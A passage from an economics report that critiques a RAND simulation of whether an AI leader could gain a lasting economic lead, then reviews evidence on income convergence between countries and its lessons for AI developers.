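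The ranges imply that the condition for learning from deployment, that βρ exceeds λ*x*λ*z*, would be met in about 86 percent of the draws without self-improvement. The number for learning from deployment is still small because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and from then on its growth depends on how much hardware it can buy. Sytsma describes learning from deployment as a plausible way to gain lasting dominance, which reinvestment in hardware then sustains.

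He then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and tested whether action could have prevented it. Action began when the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, while "ecosystem containment" limited the spread of its AI to other markets. The table shows how often each prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20:

| Policy and strength | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
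|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With self-improvement, starting strong denial while the gap was still small raised its success rate to about a quarter. The column without self-improvement covers only about 80 runs, and the difference between the columns partly reflects the size of the policies Sytsma tested. Strong denial subtracted only 0.06 from λ*x*, which could be as high as 0.50. If λ*x* was 0.25, strong denial left it at 0.19, and the technology gap kept reinforcing itself. The simulations therefore show that a modest restraint fails against strong self-improvement, but not that a larger one would.

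Sytsma presents these policies as responses by the follower, but a follower that lacks advanced chips can seldom deny them to the leader. He did not separately test a follower that spent more on its own research or built its own chip factories, which would test more directly whether it could recover.

### How much the assumptions decide

RAND chose its ranges to explore what could happen, so the share of runs that end in dominance is not an estimate of the probability of dominance. The range for λ*x* runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight are positive and assume self-improvement. That is roughly 2,500 runs with self-improvement and 1,500 without it.

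A positive λ*x* makes convergence impossible within these ranges, so every run that converged must belong to the group without self-improvement. Combining the expected size of each group with RAND's counts gives a breakdown that RAND does not report:

| Outcome after 20 years (derived) | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closing in the long run | 0% | 56% |
| Gap growing in the long run, but below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
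| Gap of 100-fold or more | 78% | 5% |

In the simulations, the chance of a 100-fold gap is about 78 percent if the technology gap is self-reinforcing and about 5 percent if it is not. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but saw only a 25 percent chance that the gap is self-reinforcing would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 23 percent. If they saw a 10 percent chance, the figure would be about 13 percent. The simulations cannot settle which probability is right, because they take the sign of λ*x* as an input. That probability has to come from evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development.

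The middle row of the table is also easy to misread, because RAND counts a run as divergent if its equations make the gap grow in the long run, however slowly. In the divergent runs that did not reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Gaps of that size are ordinary between rich countries, and many runs began with a larger one. For example, a leader that gained half a log unit a year in both technology and deployment would be about 65 percent richer after six months. In some of the divergent runs below 100-fold, the follower had probably closed part of the gap by year 20, even though the equations make the lead self-reinforcing in the long run.

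RAND's upper limit for λ*x* is also questionable. Sytsma started from the present rate of progress in AI software, equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, or about 1.4 log units a year. He assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 4.2 log units a year, that half of the software progress would improve the leader's technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would survive copying. This leaves 0.53 a year, which he rounded down to 0.5.

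But 0.53 is the speed at which the leader would pull away, whereas the model multiplies λ*x* by the size of the lead to get that speed. The two numbers match only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger gaps, the model has the leader pulling away much faster than the calculation supports. With λ*x* at 0.5, a leader whose technology was 100 times as good as the follower's would have technology about 2,000 times as good a year later.

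Even a λ*x* of 0.25, the middle of the positive range, produces impossible numbers. If the leader's technology is 28 percent better when the head start ends, it would be about ten thousand trillion times better than the follower's after 20 years. From the same starting point, any value above about 0.15 widens the technology gap alone to 100-fold within 20 years, and 44 percent of the full range lies above 0.15. Much of the headline result therefore follows from how high Sytsma set the upper limit, before any feedback from deployment or hardware.

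RAND lists other simplifications. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. If people remained important to production, using more AI would add less to output, and gaps in deployment would take longer to become gaps in income. The model also leaves out third countries, alliances and trade in goods between the two blocs. Davidson's argument suggests that leaving out trade is a serious omission, because a follower that trades with the rest of the world belongs to a larger economy than its own.

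The gaps grow without limit mainly because the model assumes that the follower closes a fixed fraction of the log gap each year, however far behind it is. RAND acknowledges in a footnote that the gaps would stay finite if catch-up became stronger as they widened. One can see this by leaving out deployment and subtracting *c*(Δ*x*)² from the technology equation, where *c* measures the extra catch-up. With λ*x* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.05, the technology gap stops growing when the leader is about seven times ahead. With λ*x* at 0.25 instead, it stops at about 150 times. Even with strong self-improvement, the follower would then stay at a fixed fraction of the leader's level while both continued to advance.

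In the model of copying from the report's first section, a follower gains a fixed share of its distance from the frontier, so its catch-up growth rises with the gap even more steeply than under RAND's rule. When the gap goes from tenfold to a hundredfold, catch-up growth doubles under RAND's rule and becomes eleven times as fast in the copying model. Neither rule is likely to hold at such distances, since a follower that is very far behind may lack the skills to copy at all.

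## Testing whether poorer countries catch up in general

For countries, economists can measure how growth changes with distance from the leader. The simplest test is the one for absolute convergence, which needs only two figures for each country: income per head at the start of a period and income per head at the end. Economists fit a straight line through all the countries:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{y_{i,T}}{y_{i,0}} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln y_{i,0} + \varepsilon_i$$

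Here *y*ᵢ,₀ is country *i*'s income at the start, *y*ᵢ,*T* is its income *T* years later, α is a constant, and εᵢ is the difference between its actual growth and the growth the line predicts. The left-hand side is average growth per year. If the slope β is −0.01, a country with half the income of another grows about 0.7 percentage points a year faster.

Multiplying β by the number of years gives a slope for the whole period, which is easier to interpret. A slope of 0 means that rich countries on average stayed richer by the same ratio. At −0.5, the line predicts that a country that began four times as rich as another ends twice as rich. At −1, income at the start does not predict income at the end. A positive slope means that the ratios widened. The equation leaves out saving, schooling and institutions because it tests absolute convergence.

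### The countries missing from Baumol's sample

Baumol's *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986) applied the test to sixteen industrial countries, using Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked from 1870 to 1979. With growth in percent a year, the slope was −0.75, so a country twice as productive as another in 1870 grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly afterwards. With growth totalled over the whole period, the slope was −0.82. Productivity in 1870 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in later growth. In 1870 an hour's work in Australia, the leader, produced about eight times as much as an hour's work in Japan, which was last. By 1979 the United States led and Japan was still last, but an hour's work in the United States produced only about twice as much.

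Baumol suggested that government policy mattered, even though his result, taken at face value, seemed to imply that a country would end up near its place on the line whether or not it had free markets or invested heavily. In his account, the benefits of one industrial country's innovations spilled over to the others. He also warned in a footnote that the close fit was partly an artefact, because Maddison had calculated the 1870 figures by projecting growth rates backwards and because productivity in 1870 appears on both sides of the equation. When Baumol looked at 72 rich and poor countries together between 1950 and 1980, the negative slope disappeared.

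The choice of the sixteen countries was a more serious problem. Maddison had deliberately studied countries that developed successfully, so his data left out any country that was rich in 1870 and later fell behind. The sample included Norway, Canada and Italy, but not Spain, Argentina or Ireland. Any country in it that was poor in 1870 must have grown quickly, or Maddison would not have picked it. The sample would therefore show poorer countries catching up even if poorer countries in general did not.

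De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, chose countries by how rich they were in 1870. He set the threshold at the income of Finland, the second poorest of Maddison's sixteen countries. This excluded Japan and added seven countries: Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. Few people in 1870 would have expected these seven to fall behind. Spain had almost 4,000 miles of railway by 1877, and Argentina, Chile and New Zealand were among the ten countries that received the most British and French investment per head before the First World War.

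The table compares the samples. The slopes come from fitting the line to the incomes per head that De Long lists, and De Long calculated the spreads (the standard deviation of the logarithm of income) himself.

| Countries | Slope over 1870–1979 | Spread in 1979 as a share of the spread in 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen that had become rich by 1979 | −0.96 | 35% |
| Twenty-two that were already rich in 1870 | −0.57 | 106% |
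| The same twenty-two without Australia | −0.44 | 131% |

Among the sixteen, differences in income in 1870 had almost no bearing on differences in 1979, and the spread of incomes shrank by about two thirds. When only the selection of countries was changed, to the twenty-two, the slope relating growth to 1870 income was much flatter and the spread did not shrink at all.

De Long argued that errors in the old statistics produced much of the −0.57 slope, which still looks like substantial catch-up. If historians underestimate a country's income in 1870, they also overestimate its growth since then, so the country looks poorer at the start and faster-growing than it was. Overestimating its 1870 income makes it look richer and slower-growing. De Long could not observe the size of these errors, so he tried several assumptions. When he assumed errors about as large as the deviations of true growth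 from the line, growth since 1870 was unrelated to income in 1870. With smaller errors, the slope was negative but not statistically significant. His conclusion about the slope therefore depends on a guess about the errors, but his comparison of spreads is more reliable. Random errors would have exaggerated the spread in 1870, so the true spread probably increased.

Baumol accepted the criticism. He and Edward Wolff then showed that the richest countries do converge even when chosen by initial income, if the group is small enough, and that catch-up within Europe after 1950 was strong. De Long also notes that nearly all the convergence among Maddison's sixteen took place after the Second World War. So the industrial countries converged for a few decades, but a good position in 1870 did not guarantee that a country would be among them. A study of AI developers that covered only those near the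 frontier today would repeat Baumol's error by leaving out any that were once close but fell behind.

### A century of widening gaps

Most of the world was much poorer than De Long's twenty-two countries, and incomes across the world as a whole have diverged over the long run. Lant Pritchett estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that the richest country had about 9 times the income per head of the poorest in 1870 and about 45 times in 1990. *Are the Poorest Catching Up?* (Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros, 2023) cites a tenfold increase from the same paper, but that figure is for the difference between incomes, which can grow faster than the ratio.

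Few poor countries have income statistics for 1870, so Pritchett started from the lowest income people can live on, which he put at about 250 dollars a year in 1985 prices. If the ratio had already been 45 in 1870, the average income in the poorest country would have been about 50 dollars, and its people would have starved. The ratio must therefore have been much smaller. This makes it very hard to deny that the ratio has grown a lot since then, though it doesn't show which country was poorest or how any particular follower fared.

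For the years after 1960 the statistics are much better. Johnson and Papageorgiou calculate average growth for three groups of countries:

| Growth in income per head, percent a year | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Middle-income countries | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Low-income countries | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 2.4 |

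Over fifty years, a country that grew at the high-income rate throughout would have quadrupled its income, while one that grew at the low-income rate would have increased it by less than half. From these data and a review of other studies, Johnson and Papageorgiou conclude that developing countries as a group made no progress in closing the income gap.

Selection can also distort a table like this, in the opposite direction from Baumol's. South Korea was poor in 1960 and is rich now. If it is counted as a high-income country throughout, its fifty years of rapid catch-up raise the average for the rich group and make the gap between the groups appear to widen more than it did. Using each country's actual income at the start avoids this problem, and that test also shows no general catch-up over the full fifty years.

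### The change in the 1990s

The 2000s are the only period in the table when the middle-income and low-income groups both outgrew the rich one. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian examined this reversal in a 2018 piece for the Center for Global Development, *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong*, and in a 2021 paper, *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*. In the 2018 piece, they repeated the test using growth from successively later starting years up to the present. They found no convergence for starting years before the 1990s. For starting years from about 1995, poorer countries tended to grow faster, and the relationship was statistically significant in all three of the main collections of national income data. Kremer, Willis and You found a similar change in a 2021 study.

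They also compared growth rates directly, without a regression. Of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 percent went on to grow faster than the average high-income country, as did 82 percent of the 62 middle-income countries. These labels date from the start of the period, so later success could not affect which countries counted as poor. The change came from both slower growth in the rich countries and faster growth in the poorer ones.

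The new convergence was slow, with a slope of about −0.005 a year. Patel and his colleagues translate this as 140 years for the average poor country to reach half the income of a rich one, but that is true only for a country that starts at a quarter of the rich level. A slope of this size halves the gap in log income in 140 years, so a country that starts at a sixteenth of the rich level reaches only a quarter. The slope is small partly because middle-income countries grew fastest, and a straight line fits that pattern badly.

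The findings in Johnson and Papageorgiou's survey and the Center for Global Development piece are compatible, although the piece calls the survey's pessimistic view "plain wrong". A test that starts in 1960 mostly picks up the divergence before 1990, which a test that starts in 1995 leaves out. At a slope of −0.005, fifteen years of convergence close only about 7 percent of the gap, far too little to make up for the previous three decades, in which the poorest countries barely grew.

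High commodity prices also helped. Johnson and Papageorgiou point out that the price of crude oil rose from about 19 dollars a barrel in 2000 to over 130 in 2008, and that countries exporting oil and minerals went from shrinking incomes in the 1990s to 3 percent growth a year in the 2000s. But growth also roughly doubled in countries that did not depend on such exports, from 1.3 to 2.7 percent, so the boom cannot be the whole explanation.

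### The stall since about 2015

Catch-up slowed or stopped about twenty years after it began. The development researchers Paul and Sumner measure inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country has the same average income and approaches 1 as income concentrates in a few countries. With each country counted once, the coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. With countries weighted by population, it fell much further, from 0.68 to 0.44, before levelling off at about the same time.

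Without China and India, the population-weighted coefficient rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024. Paul and Sumner conclude that the earlier convergence was largely an artefact of those two countries. This holds for the weighted measure, in which they represent more than a third of humanity, but it does not explain the fall in the unweighted measure, which counts them as only two countries among many. The average poor country gained on rich countries between 1990 and 2015, but some of the most populous poor countries outside China and India did not.

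The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (June 2026) projects that income per head in developing economies other than China and India will grow by only 1.3 percent in 2026 and by about 2.1 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. Relative to income in the advanced economies, these countries will not return to their 2019 position until after 2028, which the World Bank describes as nearly a decade of lost convergence. In countries affected by conflict or very weak government, income per head relative to the advanced economies will still be more than 15 percent lower in 2028 than in 2019.

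The World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026) explains that these figures divide each group's total output, at market exchange rates, by its total population, so a few large economies can hold down the average. In *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies*, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, counts by country instead. Nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019, and a quarter will be poorer at the end of 2026 than in 2019. The rest narrowed the gap during a pandemic and an energy crisis. The stall in the group average therefore combines continued catch-up in many countries with outright decline in others.

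Imam and Temple (2025) suggest in *Growth, Interrupted* that crises help to explain why catch-up speeds up and slows down. They estimate how likely a country is to move from one income group to the next, and let the probabilities change when it enters a crisis. The usual tendency to catch up probably stops during a major crisis, and conflicts and debt crises help to explain why poor countries stay poor. They estimate that fewer and shorter crises account for part of the faster convergence of the early 2000s, so the shocks since 2020 have probably slowed convergence. Those shocks do not fully explain the stall, which began about five years before the pandemic. Falling commodity prices are a better candidate for the early part, since oil had dropped below 40 dollars a barrel by 2016.

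If crises are the main cause, catch-up could resume when they end. But catch-up may soon become harder to see in the usual test, a regression across all countries. Cust and colleagues point out that China's income was below the world average until about 2020, so its rapid growth counted as evidence of convergence. Now that China is above the average, the same growth counts as evidence of divergence, and they expect the overall result to reverse in the coming years. Yet China would still be getting closer to the United States. Whether a lead is recoverable depends on the follower's distance from the leader, which the regression does not measure.

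### What a negative slope can hide

In the nineteenth century Francis Galton noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and very short parents taller ones. The spread of heights still stayed roughly constant, because some parents of ordinary height had very tall or very short children. Galton's fallacy is to conclude, from the heights of very tall and very short parents' children, that the spread is shrinking. Milton Friedman in 1992 and Danny Quah in 1993 pointed out that economists committed this fallacy when they took a negative slope as proof that income gaps were narrowing.

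The arithmetic is simple. Over a whole period, the slope equals

$$r\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_0} - 1$$

where *r* is the correlation between countries' log incomes at the start and at the end, and σ₀ and σ*T* are the spreads at the two dates. If the spread does not change, the slope is *r* − 1, so any reshuffling of countries makes it negative, as with the invented countries A and C, which traded places.

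In De Long's twenty-two countries, for example, the correlation between incomes in 1870 and 1979 is about 0.41, which is enough to produce a slope of nearly −0.6 while the spread stays almost the same. Running the test backwards, from 1979 to 1870, gives a slope of −0.61. If a negative slope always meant narrowing, incomes would have drawn together both forwards and backwards in time, which is impossible. Without Australia, the spread grew by almost a third over the period, but the slope was still negative.

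Changes in rank are also evidence on whether a leader can keep its lead. Between 1870 and 1979, Australia fell from first to ninth in income among the twenty-two countries, and Britain fell from second to fifteenth. Even if Maddison's figure for Australia in 1870 is too high, as De Long suspected, Britain's decline is well documented. A negative slope with a constant spread can thus be evidence that individual leads fade while new ones replace them, as long as the changes in rank are real and not errors in the data. The unweighted Gini coefficient measures the spread directly, and its fall between 1990 and 2015 indicates that the convergence of those years involved more than changes in rank.

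The spread of incomes across countries can narrow because poor countries rise or because rich ones falter. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, tries to separate these two causes. Using data in five-year steps from 1960 to 2019, he estimates the income that each country's investment, population growth and level of education would normally support. He then checks what happened to countries whose actual income was above this estimate, such as Japan after the late 1980s and parts of southern Europe before the euro crisis.

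Countries above their estimated path tended to grow more slowly afterwards. In the preferred estimate, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the excess over that path was associated with growth about two percentage points a year lower over the next five years. Among countries in the top income group, those above their path had a 20.7 percent chance of falling into the next group down within five years, compared with 7.7 percent for those below it. Imam attributes close to a third of convergence over the whole period to this compression at the top. That share covers only the convergence his model can assign to countries moving towards their estimated paths, not the total change in the spread. After 1990 the top contributed a smaller share, because rapid growth in large emerging economies accounted for more of the convergence.

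The estimate could itself suffer from a version of Galton's fallacy. A country with a temporary boom or an overestimated income will appear to be above its path, then appear to slow down when the boom or error disappears. Imam repeated the analysis, leaving each country's income in a given period out of the estimate for that period, which reduces but does not remove the problem. Over ten years, the link between excess income and slower growth was weaker and not statistically significant, as one would expect if some of the excess were temporary. The one-third figure is therefore only a rough indication that decline at the top contributed to convergence.

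If a follower catches up with a leader that is still growing at its usual pace, this is evidence that a determined follower can close a lead. A gap that closes because the leader stagnates doesn't show whether the follower could have closed it by its own efforts. Baumol's sixteen countries include some of both, since Japan multiplied its output per hour by about 26 over the period and Australia by only five.

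The test across all countries shows that divergence can last for more than a century and then reverse. By 1990 the gap between industrial and poorer countries had been widening for 120 years. Within a decade the typical poor country was growing faster than the typical rich one, and it continued to do so for about twenty years. A long period of widening is therefore weak evidence that a gap can never be closed. But a lead that began to shrink only after a century could still have given what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

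## Testing which conditions catching up depends on

The test for absolute convergence compares countries by income alone. In 1960 South Korea was poor, but it already had far more of its children in school than most countries at its income. Economists can add schooling, investment or institutions to the test to see whether such differences explain why some poor countries caught up and others didn't. The test then measures whether each country approaches its own steady state, rather than whether poor countries approach rich ones.

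### Approaching one's own steady state

Suppose that a country grows faster the further it is below its steady state:

$$\text{growth}_i = g + \beta\,(\ln y_i^* - \ln y_i)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the country's income per head, *y*ᵢ* is its steady-state income, and *g* is the rate at which steady-state income grows. The speed of convergence, β, is the share of the logarithmic gap that closes each year. In the previous section β was the slope of a line, which is negative when poor countries catch up, but as a speed it is positive.

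Nobody can observe a steady state directly, so economists add variables that they think determine it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{y_{i,T}}{y_{i,0}} = \alpha - \frac{1-e^{-\beta T}}{T}\ln y_{i,0} + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*X*ᵢ stands for the added variables, or controls, and γ for their effects on growth. The fraction in front of initial income is a little smaller than β because catch-up slows as a country nears its steady state. If β is 2 percent a year, the slope on initial income over 25 years is about −0.016.

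After *t* years, a share *e*^(−β*t*) of the gap remains, so the half-life is ln 2/β. At 2 percent a year, this is 0.693/0.02, or about 35 years. A country that starts at a quarter of its steady-state income would reach half of it in 35 years and 71 percent in 70.

The table shows two invented countries that both converge at this speed, country A to a steady state of 100 and country B to a steady state of 50. It leaves out the growth they share.

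| Year | Income in A | Income in B | A's income divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 35 | 71 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 84 | 35 | 2.4 |
| 105 | 92 | 42 | 2.2 |
| 140 | 96 | 46 | 2.1 |

B always grows faster, but A remains more than twice as rich. If both had started at 25, A would have pulled away until it was nearly twice as rich as B, and a test with the right controls would still have shown convergence at 2 percent a year. Conditional convergence is therefore compatible with a permanent lead.

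### What the early tests found

In *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries*, Barro (1991) studied 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. Growth had almost no relation to income in 1960, with a correlation of 0.09. Once he controlled for school enrolment, government consumption, political stability and market distortions, the correlation was −0.74. Among countries alike on these measures, an extra 1,000 dollars of income per head in 1960 went with growth 0.75 percentage points a year slower. Barro measured initial income in dollars, not logarithms, so this figure isn't a speed of convergence in the sense above.

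The link between higher income and slower growth had been hidden because richer countries also had more children in school, which went with faster growth. The two roughly cancelled out. Japan's secondary enrolment rate in 1960 was 74 percent, compared with the 31 percent expected from its income. Barro estimated that this difference added 1.5 percentage points a year to Japan's growth, and that high primary enrolment added 1.4 points to South Korea's. Even with this included, he predicted that South Korea would grow 3.7 percent a year, while it actually grew 6.0 percent. He also estimated that low enrolment reduced growth by more than a percentage point a year in Ethiopia, Sudan and Senegal.

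Errors in the income statistics seriously weakened Baumol's test but matter less in Barro's. Barro calculated that if a country's 1960 income was wrong by 10 percent and the error later disappeared, its measured growth would change by only 0.4 percentage points a year. Differences in initial income accounted for a spread of about five percentage points in annual growth.

Two papers from 1992 made conditional convergence the standard finding. Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found convergence within the United States and among countries with similar institutions. Mankiw, Romer and Weil, in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, controlled for population growth and the accumulation of physical and human capital (people's skills), following an extended Solow model. They found that countries converged at about the rate this model predicts. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Conditional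 Convergence Revisited*, point out that convergence in both papers was much slower than Solow's original model predicts.

Counting skills as capital explains the difference. Near the steady state, the speed of catch-up in Solow's model is the share of income that does not go to capital, multiplied by the sum of population growth, technical progress and the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose this sum is 6 percent a year. If machines and buildings earn a third of income, the speed is 4 percent a year and the half-life is 17 years. If skills earn another third, the speed falls to 2 percent and the half-life doubles, because returns diminish more slowly when skills and machines grow together. In *Convergence and Modernization*, Barro (2014) estimated a conditional convergence rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1960, which implies a half-life of 41 years.

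### Why some conditions lost their force

By the 2000s poor countries were growing faster than rich ones, even without controls for other differences between them. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You regressed ten-year growth on starting income, for starting years from 1960 to 2007. The slope was about 0.5 in the 1960s, so a country 2.7 times as rich as another (one unit on the logarithmic scale) grew half a percentage point a year faster. The slope was close to zero from the 1970s to the 1990s, then fell to −0.65 for the decade from 2000 and −0.76 for the decade from 2007.

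They then asked whether the conditions for growth had changed too. Of 20 measures of policy, institutions and skills that they could compare over time, 17 converged between 1985 and 2015. Average schooling rose from 6.2 to 8.8 years, while average tariffs fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percent. To connect these changes to income, they used the formula for omitted-variable bias, which gives the error from leaving a variable out of a regression:

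$$\beta - \beta^* = \delta \times \lambda$$

Here β is the slope without controls, and β* is the slope after controlling for one condition, such as political rights. δ measures how much more of that condition richer countries have. λ measures how much faster countries with more of it grow at a given level of income. If rich countries have more of something that helps growth, not controlling for it makes convergence look weaker than it is among otherwise similar countries.

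In 1985, a country 2.7 times as rich as another scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on political rights. Each standard deviation went with growth about 1.11 percentage points faster, so the richer country had an advantage of 0.60 points a year. By 2005 this had almost vanished:

| Condition | δ, 1985 | δ, 2005 | λ, 1985 | λ, 2005 | δ × λ, 1985 | δ × λ, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
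| Democracy score | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Credit to the private sector | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Years of schooling | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Population growth | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.64 | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Investment | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Most of the change for political rights came from λ. If rights had stayed as closely tied to income as they were in 1985, the advantage would still have dropped to 0.10. Credit is a more striking case because rich countries increased their lead in it while its link with growth faded. Schooling, population growth and investment kept most of their link with growth. For the other policies and institutions that can change within a few years, the strength of the link in 1985 barely predicted its strength in 2005.

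Adding ten controls at once changed the slope for 1985–1995 from 0.42 to −0.82, and the slope for 2005–2015 from −0.79 to −1.14. Kremer, Willis and You conclude that catch-up without controls became more like catch-up with controls, which did not clearly speed up. The comparison between the decades is rough because the earlier regression covers 73 countries and the later one 113, and the earlier slope with controls is very imprecise.

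The reason the links weakened is less clear. Very bad policies may hold a country back, while the smaller differences that remained by 2005 may have mattered little. The measured policies may also once have gone together with unmeasured advantages. Or, because economists in the 1990s were testing dozens of possible explanations on about a hundred countries, the patterns they found may have been partly coincidence. Kremer, Willis and You tested the first explanation but had too little data to detect such an effect. They also leave open why incomes did not converge in the two decades before 1990, when many of the policies were already converging.

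### The dispute over fixed effects

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, object that these regressions leave out permanent differences between countries. They add a country fixed effect, a separate constant for each country that captures whatever keeps its income high or low. Suppose countries A and B have reached their steady-state incomes of 100 and 50 and now grow at the same rate. A regression without fixed effects would give a slope of zero. Yet if a recession pushed B down to 45, it might return to 50 within a few years, and the zero slope would not show this strong pull towards B's own steady state.

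Acemoglu and Molina estimated each country separately and found convergence in this sense in more than 88 percent of them, although the slope for all countries together was about zero. With fixed effects, they found convergence in every decade and no clear trend. They attribute the apparent change since 1990 to a bias that varied over time. They also dispute that institutions matter less than they used to. They estimate that a lasting change to democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent after 25 years, and that this effect has not weakened.

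Kremer, Willis and You reply that they want to study the differences that fixed effects absorb. If B improves its schools and its steady state rises from 50 to 80, the interesting event is the change in B's constant. They let the constants vary by decade and found that the spread between countries had narrowed since 1990. They withdrew a claim that the constants were unstable after Acemoglu and Molina found that the constants had correlations above 0.95 between decades. Both findings can be true, because countries can keep nearly the same relative positions from one decade to the next while the distances between them slowly shrink.

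The two sides are partly measuring different things, as the range of estimated speeds shows. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, applied several methods to 157 countries. The table adds Barro's estimate with controls for comparison, and gives the half-life that each speed implies:

| What the test allows for | Speed per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between countries | 0.3–0.6% | 120–217 years |
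| Differences in measured characteristics (Barro) | 1.7% | 41 years |
| A separate level for each country, with the same long-run growth | 2.7% | 26 years |
| A separate level, growth path and speed for each country | 11% | 6 years |

Pesaran and Smith note that the fastest speed matches the length of a business cycle. That speed describes how soon a country returns to its usual path after a recession, which has little to do with whether it ever reaches the leader. They also argue that the slower estimates are biased towards zero. But in simulations, *A Monte Carlo Study of Growth Regressions* (Hauk and Wacziarg, 2004) found that errors in the data make fixed-effects estimates greatly overstate the speed, while a simple comparison of country averages understates it somewhat.

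Poorer countries did grow faster on average after 2000, as Kremer, Willis and You found, and the choice of controls can't change that. Even Pesaran and Smith, who reject the study's conclusions, find a small but statistically significant negative slope for 1990–2019 without controls. The explanation for this faster growth is much less certain. A weaker correlation between institutions and growth does not show that institutions matter less, and Acemoglu and Molina find the opposite for democracy. Their result isn't settled either, because the effect of democracy shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when Pesaran and Smith allow countries to follow different growth paths. Capital and the protection of property against seizure remain significant in their tests.

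### Capital and skills, or better methods

A follower can catch up by accumulating more machines and skills or by using what it has more productively. Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, separates these two routes for 84 countries outside sub-Saharan Africa. The country at the 90th percentile of income had about 16 times the income of the country at the 10th percentile in 1980 and 10 times in 2019.

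He divides this change between capital relative to output, skills, and total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured inputs do not explain. Most earlier studies assumed that capital earns a third of income everywhere, but he uses estimates that differ between countries and are usually higher. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the narrowing under each assumption. A negative figure means the factor widened the income gap.

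| Factor | 1980–2019, varying capital shares | 1980–2019, one third everywhere | 2000–2019, varying capital shares | 2000–2019, one third everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 89% | 52% | 43% | 24% |
| Skills | 43% | 43% | 11% | 11% |
| TFP | −33% | 4% | 44% | 65% |

Over the whole period since 1980, capital and skills account for nearly all or more than all of the narrowing, whichever assumption is made about capital shares. After 2000, the main contributor depends on that assumption, and with equal capital shares it was total factor productivity. The result also leaves out sub-Saharan Africa, where catch-up was weakest.

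This kind of accounting does not show what caused the investment. Firms may have built factories in a poor country because better government or imported technology had made the factories profitable. Verma measures capital relative to output to reduce this problem, since higher productivity tends to raise both together. His results still suggest that the followers that narrowed the gap had to build up equipment and skills on a large scale, and could not rely on copying methods alone.

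### Factories compared with whole economies

Followers seem to have caught up without any special conditions in formal manufacturing, which covers registered factories but not home workshops. *Converging to Convergence* reports that the economist Dani Rodrik found absolute convergence there, although economies as a whole had not converged.

Manufacturing can catch up while the country as a whole barely does, if manufacturing is small. Imagine a country where 5 percent of people work in factories at 20 percent of the frontier's productivity, and everyone else works at 10 percent of it. Average productivity is 10.5 percent of the frontier. If the factories triple their relative productivity to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the average rises only to 12.5 percent. For the whole country to catch up, many more people would have to move into the factories, or farms and services would have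 to improve too.

Factories may also catch up more easily because they can buy the same machines as foreign competitors and must meet similar standards to sell abroad. A village shop faces less of this pressure. Findings on catch-up can therefore differ depending on whether one studies a technology, an industry or a country. A Chinese AI developer could match an American one while Chinese businesses overall used AI much less, and the reverse is also possible.

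### The conditions for an AI developer

Fewer resources can give a follower in AI a lower steady state too, but controlling for those resources could make the lead look easier to close than it is. Suppose a follower has half the leader's chips and performs as well as anyone could with them. A conditional test would show no disadvantage beyond the shortage of chips. But if the leader can afford more chips because it is ahead, as in RAND's hardware loop, the shortage is part of what sustains the lead, and controlling for it would remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

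Five conditions would play the part that saving, schooling and institutions play for countries:

- Compute, meaning the chips on which a developer trains and runs its models, is the closest equivalent of physical capital. A follower can raise its steady state by buying or making more, unless export controls or a lack of factories prevent it.
- Researchers correspond to human capital. Barro cites an older idea that skills also make it easier to absorb discoveries from elsewhere, so a shortage of researchers could slow both invention and copying.
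- Electricity determines how many of those chips a developer can run. More of it does little for a follower that has no chips to power.
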